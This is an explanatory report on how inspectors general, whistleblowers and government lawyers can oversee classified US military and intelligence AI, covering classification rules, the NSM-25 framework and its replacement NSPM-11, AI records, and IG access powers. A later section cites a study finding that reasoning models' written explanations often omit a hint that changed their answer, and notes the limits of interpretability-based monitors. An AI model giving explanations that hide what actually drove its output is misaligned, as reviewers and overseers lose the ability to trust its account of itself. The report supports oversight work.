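# Inspectors General, Whistleblowers and Government Lawyers as Checks on Classified AI in the United States: What Each Can and Cannot See

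## How secret programmes are checked from the inside, and what AI changes

US defence and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in secret programmes. The public cannot examine these programmes, few courts hear of them, and only some members of Congress are told about them. Much of the checking therefore falls to people inside the executive branch: inspectors general, who audit and investigate the agencies; employees who report wrongdoing (whistleblowers); and government lawyers, who advise on what the law allows. Secrecy has always made their work hard. AI adds a separate difficulty, because even someone with full access to an AI system may be unable to find out why it gave a particular answer.

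A few uses are public. The best known is Project Maven, which the Department of Defense (DOD) set up in 2017 to apply computer vision, software that recognises things in images, to drone video. People cannot watch all of that footage, so the software searches thousands of hours of it for threatening activity and ultimately for potential targets, as the law professor Ashley Deeks describes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The Maven name now also refers to the Maven Smart System, a much broader data platform from the company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). DOD's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its own access on 1 October 2026 (Vincent,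 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

DOD also runs commercial AI models on classified work. In September 2026 it was preparing to move all such work off Anthropic's models within weeks and had begun to deploy models tuned for military use (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A pilot programme announced the following month will apply AI to the department's handling of classified information itself (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Outsiders know about such systems mostly because officials choose to talk about them, and officials can choose to say less. In November 2026 experts were urging DOD's renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor had (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered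 rebrand*).

### Who may see a secret

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic rules for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, administers it. An authorised official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and if it falls into one of eight categories. Several of the categories easily cover AI: weapons systems, intelligence methods, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. The expected harm determines the level, which is "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new, and this provision could presumably cover a dataset for training an AI model.

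A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to read classified documents. To read one, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the contents for their job. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the top secret level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

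For the most sensitive work, agencies add compartments, which restrict information to people admitted to a particular programme. They protect intelligence sources and methods as sensitive compartmented information. For especially sensitive projects, only a few senior officials may create special access programmes, when they find the ordinary rules insufficient, and the number of people with access must be "reasonably small". If a programme is extraordinarily sensitive, the agency head can limit even the Information Security Oversight Office's access to that office's director. So an auditor or lawyer with a top secret clearance may have no right to examine an AI system in the same building.

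The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and it invites people who hold classified information to challenge its classification. Both safeguards are limited because only someone who already has access to the information can tell that it was wrongly classified.

### Why courts, the press and most of Congress see little

When someone sues over a secret programme, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of civil cases if disclosure would harm national security. Elsea and Liu (2022) trace the privilege's modern form to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) in *The State Secrets Privilege*. Three civilians had died when a military aircraft testing secret electronic equipment crashed, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold the report,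 even from a judge. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online and alleged that it contained nothing about secret equipment, but the courts would not reopen the matter.

The state secrets privilege can end a whole case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued in 2015 over "Upstream", a National Security Agency programme that collects data from the cables carrying communications into and out of the country. An appeals court found a genuine factual dispute over whether Wikimedia had standing (the right to bring the suit), but held that secrecy made the dispute impossible to litigate, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds dismissal of Wikimedia lawsuit against NSA* (2021). The Supreme Court left that ruling in place, as the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't revive lawsuit over NSA surveillance* (2023) reports.

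Reporters depend on official releases and leaks. An employee who leaks classified information risks dismissal, loss of their security clearance and possibly prosecution. Freedom of Information Act requests are of limited help, because an agency may, with senior approval, classify a document after someone has requested it.

Congress has better access on paper. Its members need no clearance, only a need to know, and the president must by statute keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the agency concerned decides which of its activities are significant enough to report. For a covert action, an operation abroad in which the US role is meant to stay hidden, the president may in extraordinary circumstances notify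 only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. After 180 days the president must inform the full committees or explain why not. For other sensitive intelligence work, the executive sometimes briefs only the four committee leaders, a custom with no basis in statute. Critics of both arrangements object that the leaders briefed cannot properly consult colleagues or staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. This is a serious handicap on a technical subject, because staff are the most likely to know what to ask.

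Military programmes have a parallel arrangement under section 119 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, in the GovInfo edition of the US Code, which requires DOD to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme. The section also required yearly reports on such programmes, but allowed details to be withheld from everyone except the committees' chairs and senior minority members. According to a note in the Code, the yearly reports ended in 2021.

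### The three internal checks

Government lawyers serve the officials who run the agencies. Each agency has a general counsel, its chief lawyer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) ranks above them, and the executive branch treats its opinions as binding. Lawyers do most of their work before an agency acts, advising officials whether a proposal is lawful and on what conditions. Few officials want to proceed against a written legal objection, so the advice carries weight, but officials still make the decision and largely choose which proposals the lawyers see.

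An inspector general (IG) heads the office that audits and investigates an agency from within. IGs report to both the agency's head and Congress, which gives them what independence they have. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 agencies and parts of agencies that do intelligence work. An IG usually begins a review after a system is in use or a complaint has come in, and ends it with a report, which may be classified. The agency can decline to follow the report's recommendations.

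Whistleblowers are analysts, engineers, soldiers or contractors' staff who notice something wrong in the course of other work. They can disclose it at any time, including while a system is still being built. The law protects them from retaliation only if they make a protected disclosure, which is one that goes through an approved channel to someone entitled to receive it, such as an Inspector General. Giving classified material to a newspaper does not qualify. Whistleblowers also have no right to investigate, so they know only what they came across in their work.

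None of these people can normally order an agency to switch a system off. That power belongs to the officials in charge of the programme and their superiors, up to the president, while Congress can legislate or cut off the money. Deeks told an audience in March 2026 that "none" of the possible substitutes for Congress and the courts, including executive branch lawyers, "provides comprehensive oversight" (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

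### Why a learned model is hard to read

Suppose an agency wants software that flags suspicious vehicles. A programmer could write a rule that flags any lorry that stops at the same compound more than three times in a week. A lawyer can read the rule, ask why the threshold is three, and point out that it will also flag a bakery's delivery lorry.

In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rule that programmers would otherwise write. Developers collect examples, perhaps a million aerial images that people have labelled "suspicious" or "not suspicious". They start with a mathematical function containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are more or less random at first. A training program feeds in an image, compares the function's output with the human label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats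 this many times. When errors are rare enough, the developers freeze the weights. The resulting model is a very long list of numbers, with a recipe for combining them with the pixels of a new image to give a score, such as 0.87 for "suspicious". Developers make the large language models behind chatbots by the same kind of process, first training them to predict the next piece of a text.

Nobody wrote down the rule that such a model follows. Deeks writes that users and even programmers generally cannot get at the algorithm's internal processes. That may be literally true for an agency that rents a vendor's model, but it is a little too strong for the developer, who can print out every weight but cannot read the model's rule from them. No single weight means "lorry" or "compound". The score comes from all the weights together, and it may depend on something no one intended, such as the kind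 of road on which the suspicious vehicles in the training images happened to be driving. Researchers can trace only parts of these computations. Asking a language model for its reasons does not settle the matter either, because the explanation is more output and may not describe how the model reached its first answer.

A reviewer can test an opaque model by running it on ten thousand images whose contents are already known and counting its mistakes. This test measures how often the model errs on similar images, but it does not explain why the model flagged one particular van, which is usually what a lawyer or an investigator wants to know.

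### The double black box

The term "double black box", for the opacity of AI inside the secrecy of government, comes from Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Deeks teaches at the University of Virginia and was deputy legal advisor to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. She starts from the premise that government should act lawfully and competently, and that someone should answer for its errors. She argues that secrecy already weakens all three and that the opacity of AI weakens them further. *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book published by the Miller Center, is the fullest short version of her argument.

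Secrecy prevents most of the lawsuits that would otherwise press an agency to obey the law, so the executive branch's own lawyers have to do more to keep the agency within it. AI makes it harder for those lawyers to learn the basis for a recommendation.

Secrecy can also reduce competence. Fewer people work on a secret policy, which can make the policy worse and its failures easier to hide. Deeks cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two US destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force if more officials and legislators had known the truth. With AI, the group is smaller still, because fewer people can judge whether a system works. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed officials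 who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission closed in 2021, and officials have become more familiar with AI since. Training can remedy this lack of knowledge, but the model would remain opaque even to a fully trained official.

Secrecy can hinder accountability because outsiders may not be able to tell even which agency acted, such as whether DOD or the CIA carried out a drone strike that killed civilians. AI adds to the number of people who might be at fault. If a model misidentifies a target, the error could lie with whoever gathered the training data, the vendor, the agency's engineers, the operator or the commander. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability". She acknowledges that some of it has little to do with machine learning, since contractors blur responsibility in other fields too. She contrasts this with Volvo, which accepted responsibility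 in advance for accidents that its self-driving cars cause. A government could adopt a rule accepting responsibility in the same way, even if the model is opaque.

Human officials are black boxes too, and the reasons they give can be mistaken or invented. But a reviewer can put an official under oath, compare the answers with those of colleagues, and recommend discipline. None of this works on a model's weights, so the reviewer has to question the people who work with the model, who may honestly not know why it produced a given output.

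Deeks writes that secrecy can lead even well-meaning people into sloppiness and groupthink, so worrying about the double black box does not imply that officials act with bad intent or incompetence. Officials have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, and outsiders with different perspectives and missions help correct for those biases.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, the civil liberties lawyer Faiza Patel (2025) accepts Deeks's thesis but doubts some of the conclusions Deeks draws from it. Patel thinks the outer box is less fixed than agencies suggest. After Congress required the government to review important rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for declassification, the public learned a good deal about surveillance programmes that had long been hidden. Patel is more sceptical about Deeks's proposal that the executive notify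 Congress of high-risk uses of AI, as it does of covert actions. Such notification requires a discrete act that somebody can identify and report, but a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously and produce many outputs.

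## The rules and the records that any reviewer works from

Auditors measure what an agency did against laws, policies and standards, which they call criteria. Suppose a model flags a bakery's van as suspicious and soldiers stop it at gunpoint. An auditor who establishes this has found a mistake, but can call it a violation only if somebody broke a rule, such as a requirement to test the model on local traffic before relying on it. Government lawyers use the same rules when they advise on a system in advance, and an employee who reports wrongdoing has a stronger case if they can point to a rule that was broken.

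The Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict bind an agency whether or not it uses AI, but they contain little about how well a model must perform or what an agency must document about it. For most of the federal government, a memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, fills part of that gap. The current version, M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era one in 2025. Neither version covers AI inside a "national security system", a statutory category that includes computer systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as well as systems that handle classified information. Classified AI therefore depends on a separate set of rules, and two presidents have written versions of them within two years.

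### What NSM-25 required

The White House issued President Biden's version in two documents in October 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, gave agencies their general instructions, and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules.

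The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to remove the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Some of the bans forbade only what was already unlawful. All of them applied only to AI used with a prohibited "intent or purpose", which would have made violations harder for an auditor to establish. A model that unintentionally put one ethnic group at a disadvantage would not have broken the bans, though the framework's separate requirements on bias might have covered it.

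For everyday review the "high-impact" category mattered more. It covered AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, privacy or civil rights, among other things. The framework presumed that some uses were high-impact, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist where that could affect their liberty, and identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action. The framework left autonomous weapons to a DOD directive, which NSPM-11 later ordered the department to update. Agencies decided which of their own systems were high-impact, and most of the requirements were optional for systems that were not. If the soldiers stopped the van because the software flagged it, the flag was presumably a principal basis for the stop. But if the agency maintained that the flag was one item among several, it could argue that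 the system was not high-impact.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits, risks and possible failures in writing, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency also had to train operators in the system's limits and give them a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. After deployment, it had to keep monitoring the system and guard against staff relying on it too much.

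An auditor can use requirements like these without understanding machine learning, because each should produce a document. If the agency cannot provide a risk assessment, that is already a finding. But the framework set no accuracy figure for any use and qualified many duties with phrases such as "to the extent practicable", so an agency could comply with a test that proved very little.

An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any of the practices for a particular system, for up to a year at a time, by finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to keep a central list of waivers and tell the president's national security adviser about each one within three days. DOD and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact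 uses every year and send the inventory to the national security adviser. The inventory and the waiver list were perhaps the most valuable parts of the framework for an internal reviewer. An IG could have learned from them which systems existed and where the agency had waived the rules, and it is hard to plan an audit without that information.

The framework did not mention inspectors general. It left the legal powers of existing oversight officials unchanged and gave most of the new reporting duties to privacy and civil liberties officers. Lawyers had seats on each agency's AI governance board, and NSM-25 separately directed the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions that AI raises for intelligence agencies.

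It went further on whistleblowers. Agencies had to update their procedures so that anyone using AI for military or intelligence purposes could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to an oversight official, and had to accept anonymous complaints where appropriate. But one sentence might have deterred people from reporting, because it offered confidentiality to staff who raised concerns and then excluded "significant misconduct", including violations of law. The drafters probably meant that people could not use confidentiality to hide their own misconduct, but a nervous analyst could easily read the exclusion as a warning that the most serious complaints would not stay confidential.

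Agencies had 180 days to begin following the risk practices. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months into the Trump administration, and the practices remained in effect for a little over thirteen months after that.

### What NSPM-11 put in its place

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

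The memorandum's policy has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Under adaptation, they are to buy commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers where possible, and otherwise customise or build it. Under assurance, they must test their AI, ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and ensure that no company can switch it off or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under accountability, they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" are responsible for compliance.

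Those are the same officials whose conduct an IG would examine. NSPM-11 does not mention inspectors general, whistleblowers or general counsels. The Attorney General is an addressee but receives no task. The memorandum does not take away any reviewer's legal powers, because statutes create the IGs and protect whistleblowers, and a presidential memorandum cannot amend a statute. But reviewers did lose a list of things that an agency had to do and document, and an instruction to tell staff how to complain about AI.

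The assurance pillar supplies some criteria, and NSPM-11 defines its terms. Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". To assess the software that flagged the van, an auditor would need to know what performance was required and under what conditions. If the agency never wrote this down, the auditor has nothing to measure against. Controllability is more promising because the memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct it when necessary. An agency that cannot find out what its system did last March would struggle to claim that ability, though an agency could monitor a system without keeping a record of what it did.

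More detailed rules were supposed to follow. OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body governed under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. A classified annex was due by the same date. There seems to be no public report that either document appeared or is late, though the government may have issued the annex without announcing it. The governance policy matters more to reviewers because NSPM-11 says it should match the civilian AI rules as far as appropriate, so it could restore some of what the framework contained.

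In the meantime, a reviewer may first have to work out which rules applied on a given day. The framework is the natural standard for conduct before 5 June 2026, since auditors normally judge an agency by the rules in force at the time. The standard for later conduct is less clear, because NSPM-11 does not specify whether "associated guidance" includes the guidance that departments wrote for themselves under NSM-25. Agency heads must revise their policies once the new government-wide guidance is out, which suggests that the old internal policies may remain in force until then.

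The criteria could also change again soon. In October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton now oversees the intelligence agencies that use AI and also advises the president on how to govern it.

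Rules set by statute are more stable, because a president cannot rescind them as President Trump rescinded NSM-25. Congress passed the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Its AI provisions include work by the National Security Agency on protecting advanced models from theft, and measures on how intelligence agencies develop, buy and share AI. These provisions are much narrower than the framework was.

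### Defenders and critics of the new memorandum

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to get the best systems to soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring that they use them responsibly. Some outsiders broadly agree. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco credits the memorandum with progress towards modernising the institutions and picks out its plans for updated military policies and more technical staff.

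The fullest defence of Trump's national security AI memorandum comes from Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. His essay is paired with one by Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen argues that because the government depends on AI it did not design and cannot replicate, it must rely on contracts and testing for assurances it cannot get by building the technology itself. He reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, and as moving testing from a voluntary civilian scheme into the national security agencies. The argument has some appeal for a reviewer, because an agency that runs its own tests will hold the results. But Nguyen also writes that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wants Congress to write the safeguards into law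 and fund independent evaluation.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. Experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to answer for military AI, and the Biden memorandum said much the same. But he has doubts about the implementation, because this kind of accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he thinks many people do not trust this White House to do so.

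EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without telling them how, whereas the earlier framework listed concrete steps. EPIC also notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too. The memorandum cannot reduce those protections, but an agency that copied its wording into internal rules could leave its auditors with criteria narrower than the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

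EPIC's first objection is the stronger of the two, at least for a reviewer. Nguyen and Horowitz may be right that responsibility belongs with commanders, but an auditor can't judge whether a commander met that responsibility without knowing what the commander should have done. Until the governance policy is public, outsiders can't tell how much of this it specifies.

### What an AI system leaves behind

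A review also depends on evidence. Stopping the bakery's van would leave up to seven kinds of record, usually held by more than one organisation.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agency and vendor | What the agency bought, which uses the terms allow, who may change the model | How people actually used it |
| Training data | Vendor for a commercial model; agency if it labelled its own images | Whether the examples resembled the place and the task | Which examples led to a particular output |
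| Weights and version history | Vendor, or agency if it has its own copy | Which model ran, so that a reviewer can run it again | Why the model gave that output |
| Test results | Vendor for general tests; agency for tests on its own task | How often the model erred on the test material | How often it errs in conditions that nobody tested |
| Audit log | Whoever runs the platform | Who used the system, what went in and what came out | What the user thought of the output |
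| Human decision | Agency | Who decided, when and on what authority | How far the output swayed them |
| Outcome | Agency, if anyone recorded it | Whether the flag was right | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

A reviewer must be able to link these records. The natural starting point is the audit log, which might show that the model gave the van a score of 0.87 at 14:02 and that a particular analyst opened the alert. If the log also records the model version, the reviewer can look up the test report for that version and run the same image through the same weights. Otherwise, the reviewer may end up testing a model that the agency installed three months after the incident.

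The version history has to cover more than the weights. Someone chose the score above which the software raises an alert, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would have put the van on the analyst's screen without any change to the model. A language model's answer also depends on the standing instructions that the agency or vendor wrote and on any documents the software supplied with the question. Many language models generate text partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer. A reviewer can run the question a hundred times to see how often the model gives the disputed answer, but may never reproduce the original output.

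Training data is the record an agency is least likely to have. The White House framework anticipated this by requiring an agency that could not see the data to get a description of it from the supplier, and to document where the data came from and whether it suited the task. A reviewer can learn from such a description that a vehicle detector was trained entirely on desert footage, but would need to see the labelled footage to discover that the labellers had marked every van near a checkpoint as suspicious. A large language model's training text, however, is far too long for anyone to read.

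Test results can look more conclusive than they are because they are numbers. A common measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless vehicles that the system flags. It applies only to traffic like that in the test, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms on a busy road. Vendors' published scores are less relevant still, since they usually measure general ability rather than performance on the agency's task. NSPM-11 ordered DOD and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods for national security AI to White House officials by early October 2026, which could at least make agencies' results comparable.

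The gaps in a log depend on its purpose. DOD has guidance on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems throughout their life, including monitoring. A log kept to catch intruders will record logins and unusual traffic, but it need not keep the image of the van. Storage is expensive, so an agency may keep the alerts and discard everything else, and then no reviewer can count the hostile vehicles the model missed. Logs of classified work are themselves classified, and if the drone footage belongs to a compartment, the log may too.

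The record of the human decision is often the least detailed, and may contain only a name, a time and a click on "approve". A click four seconds after the alert suggests that the analyst did not examine the footage, though the analyst may have been watching it for ten minutes beforehand. Reviewers can interview the people involved, but even an honest analyst may misjudge how much the score mattered. People tend to trust a machine's suggestion without noticing that they do, which psychologists call automation bias.

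Records of outcomes are incomplete in a way that makes the system look more accurate than it is. The soldiers searched the van and found bread, so that error is on file, but any vehicles the model wrongly passed over went unrecorded because nobody searched them. In intelligence work, the truth about a flagged person may not emerge for years, if at all, so an agency's records can show few mistakes simply because it never learned of them.

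### Asking the model, and looking inside it

If a reviewer files a language model's explanation of its own answer, the record may leave out something that affected that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

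Both models are long out of date, and the rates for current ones will differ. The method is still useful to a reviewer because it tests a model's explanation against its behaviour. If a model's explanation for flagging a traveller is an unusual route, the reviewer can change the route, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still flags the traveller, the explanation is at best incomplete. The reviewer needs a working copy of the right version to do this, but no special insight into the model.

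Specialists can go further and examine the model's internal computations, a field called interpretability. They record the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes. Anthropic has one of the leading teams. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team has moved from that aim to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

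Internal evidence can therefore give a reviewer leads. If a tool indicated that a model was attending to a traveller's religion, an IG would have good reason to run tests that varied only the religion. The tool's output alone would be too weak a basis for a finding of unlawful discrimination. The work also requires the model's weights and people who know how to study them. For a commercial model, most of those people work for the vendor, so an IG who relied on them would be relying on the company to investigate its own product.

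### What the vendor keeps

Vendors have commercial reasons to withhold much of this evidence. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a description of the training data may help a competitor or a plaintiff. Under defence procurement rules, the government generally gets broad rights in software and data whose development it paid for, but when it buys a commercial product it generally gets the same licence as other customers unless it negotiates more. The most capable models are commercial products, so an agency that signs the standard terms may have no right to see how the vendor trained or tested the model it uses.

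The time to fix this is before the agency signs a contract, when it can still choose another vendor. It can ask the vendor to keep old versions for a fixed period, hand over test reports, allow independent testing and help with later investigations. NSPM-11 requires none of these terms, but it does bar vendors from materially changing a system without the government's approval. That could help indirectly, since an agency that has to approve such changes ought to have a list of them. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, so future contracts may be the best place to see what the pillars mean in practice.

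Secrecy may also prevent a vendor from seeing what an agency does with its model on a classified network. The vendor then knows how the model was made and the agency knows how its staff used it, so a reviewer needs both to cooperate. The vendor and the agency may be on poor terms by then. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. DOD, which wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

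Reviewers may still need evidence about a model after the agency's contract for it ends. A complaint about a decision made in the spring may reach an IG in the winter, after the agency has switched suppliers. Unless the agency kept a copy of the old model or a right to call on the old vendor, the reviewer can read the log of the model's outputs but can no longer run the model.

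## What inspectors general may demand, and what stays out of reach

An inspector general who takes up a complaint like that one needs legal power to obtain whatever records survive. Most departments' inspectors general get that power from the Inspector General Act of 1978, which now covers DOD and the National Security Agency (NSA), among many others. Congress wrote separate statutes for the CIA's inspector general in 1989 and for the IC IG in 2010. Before 2010, no inspector general had authority over intelligence matters that involved more than one agency, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* for the six months to March 2026.

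### Records, people and subpoenas

The statutes differ in detail but give much the same powers. An IG can normally open a review without a complaint or the agency's permission. The office's staff can then demand the agency's records, interview its employees and put them under oath. The IC IG has a right of access to any employee or contractor in the intelligence community and to all the information the office needs, whatever its classification or compartment. Employees who refuse to cooperate risk losing their jobs, and contractors risk losing their contracts.

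In practice an IG has less freedom to choose subjects than this suggests. The IC IG's auditors and inspectors finished five projects between October 2025 and March 2026. Congress had ordered three, and professional standards required a fourth, a review of another IG's audit office. They chose only the fifth themselves, after a hotline tip about the unit that keeps the Director's office running in an emergency. An AI audit has to compete for the same few staff as financial statement audits and cybersecurity checks.

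Even a broadly worded law can leave access in dispute. The 1978 act gave IGs access to "all" records, but in 2015 the OLC concluded that other laws sometimes barred the Justice Department from giving its own inspector general wiretap, grand jury and credit records. The IG got Congress to overrule that reading by amending the act in 2016, but for more than a year executive branch lawyers had decided what the IG could read.

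An IG may not subpoena a federal agency, so subpoenas are used to get material from outside the government. Most IGs can subpoena documents and data but not testimony. DOD's inspector general can also compel testimony from people who are not federal employees. The IC IG issued no subpoenas in the six months to March 2026, though it helped the Justice Department and others obtain eight from grand juries. The lack of IG subpoenas is hard to interpret, because companies that want more government work often hand over documents when an IG asks.

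The IC IG reports twice a year to the Director of National Intelligence, who has 30 days to pass each report to the congressional intelligence committees, with comments if desired. Each report must certify whether the IC IG's office had full and direct access to the information it needed. If the IC IG reports a particularly serious problem, the Director must forward that report within seven days. The office says its earlier discussions with Congress about AI in the Director's office led to several of the AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence act.

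### When an official may stop a review

For most civilian departments the 1978 act forbids the agency's head to block an audit. Defence and intelligence are among the exceptions.

| Inspector general | Who may stop a review | Grounds | How Congress finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOD | Secretary of Defense | To preserve national security interests, if the review needs access to operational plans, intelligence or similarly sensitive matters | The IG tells the committees within 30 days; the Secretary then has 30 days to give reasons |
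| CIA | CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | The director sends the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days |
| IC IG | Director of National Intelligence | To protect vital national security interests | The Director sends the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days |

The Secretary and the Director hold similar powers over the IGs of several defence intelligence agencies.

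Officials appear to have used these powers rarely. Having to explain the decision to Congress deters them, because committees that learned of a formal order to stop an audit of a targeting system would know there was something to ask about. But an IG who knows such an order is possible may agree to a narrower review, and nobody has to report that. Classified AI would usually qualify under the DOD wording, because most of it concerns intelligence or operational plans. The IC IG's position is also a little awkward because the Director who can halt the office's reviews now runs the White House's AI policy too.

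### Two accounts of access

In its latest certification, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reports that it "lacks organic technical access" to most records held by intelligence agencies outside the Director's own office, although the statute promises direct access. Its staff must request these records, often from people who work in units close to the subject of the review or even led by the person under investigation. The office warns that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". It also reports substantive delays during the period, some of them caused by other IGs' offices with their own priorities. The details are in the classified version.

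The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 identifies no attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence. According to the report, the NSA did not refuse, delay or restrict access to records or constrain the office's budget, and it agreed to every recommendation.

Both accounts may well be true. The NSA's inspectors work inside one agency, on its premises, and deal with the same managers year after year. The IC IG has to get information from agencies that answer to different department heads and keep their records on separate networks. The two reports also cover different periods. An IG that never asked to test a model could truthfully report full cooperation, so how much such a report tells readers depends on what the IG requested.

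Compartments make this worse. Under the IC IG's statute, classification or compartmentation is not a sufficient reason to refuse access, but someone still has to admit each auditor to the programme, and the auditor has to know that the programme exists to ask about it. If an agency admits two auditors to a compartment and neither has worked with machine learning, the office has legal access but little ability to evaluate what it sees. Bringing in a specialist requires another request to the people who run the programme, who then learn what the auditors are interested in.

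### Querying a model

None of the three statutes was written with AI models in mind. An IG has a strong claim to an agency's audit logs, test reports and any copy of the weights it holds, since these are all records or data. It is less clear whether an IG can insist on using the system. The answer to a new question does not exist until somebody runs the model, so demanding it is not quite the same as demanding a record. The 1978 act lets an IG ask federal agencies for assistance as well as information, which ought to cover asking engineers to run a test. But agencies must help only so far as is practicable, so an agency could delay the test by saying its system is busy.

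Suppose an IG wants to know whether the software that flagged the bakery's van flags delivery vans in general. The easiest thing to get is a report from the team that runs the software, but it will cover only what the team thought worth testing. The IG's auditors could instead count the vans in the logs, but they would miss anything the agency had not kept. They would learn more by collecting a few hundred images of delivery vans and watching an operator run the software on them. But the operator's colleagues would then know in advance what was being tested, and the auditors would have to trust them that the model version and alert threshold matched those in use on the day the bakery's van was flagged. With a copy of the model on their own computer, the auditors could vary the images and the threshold without telling anyone.

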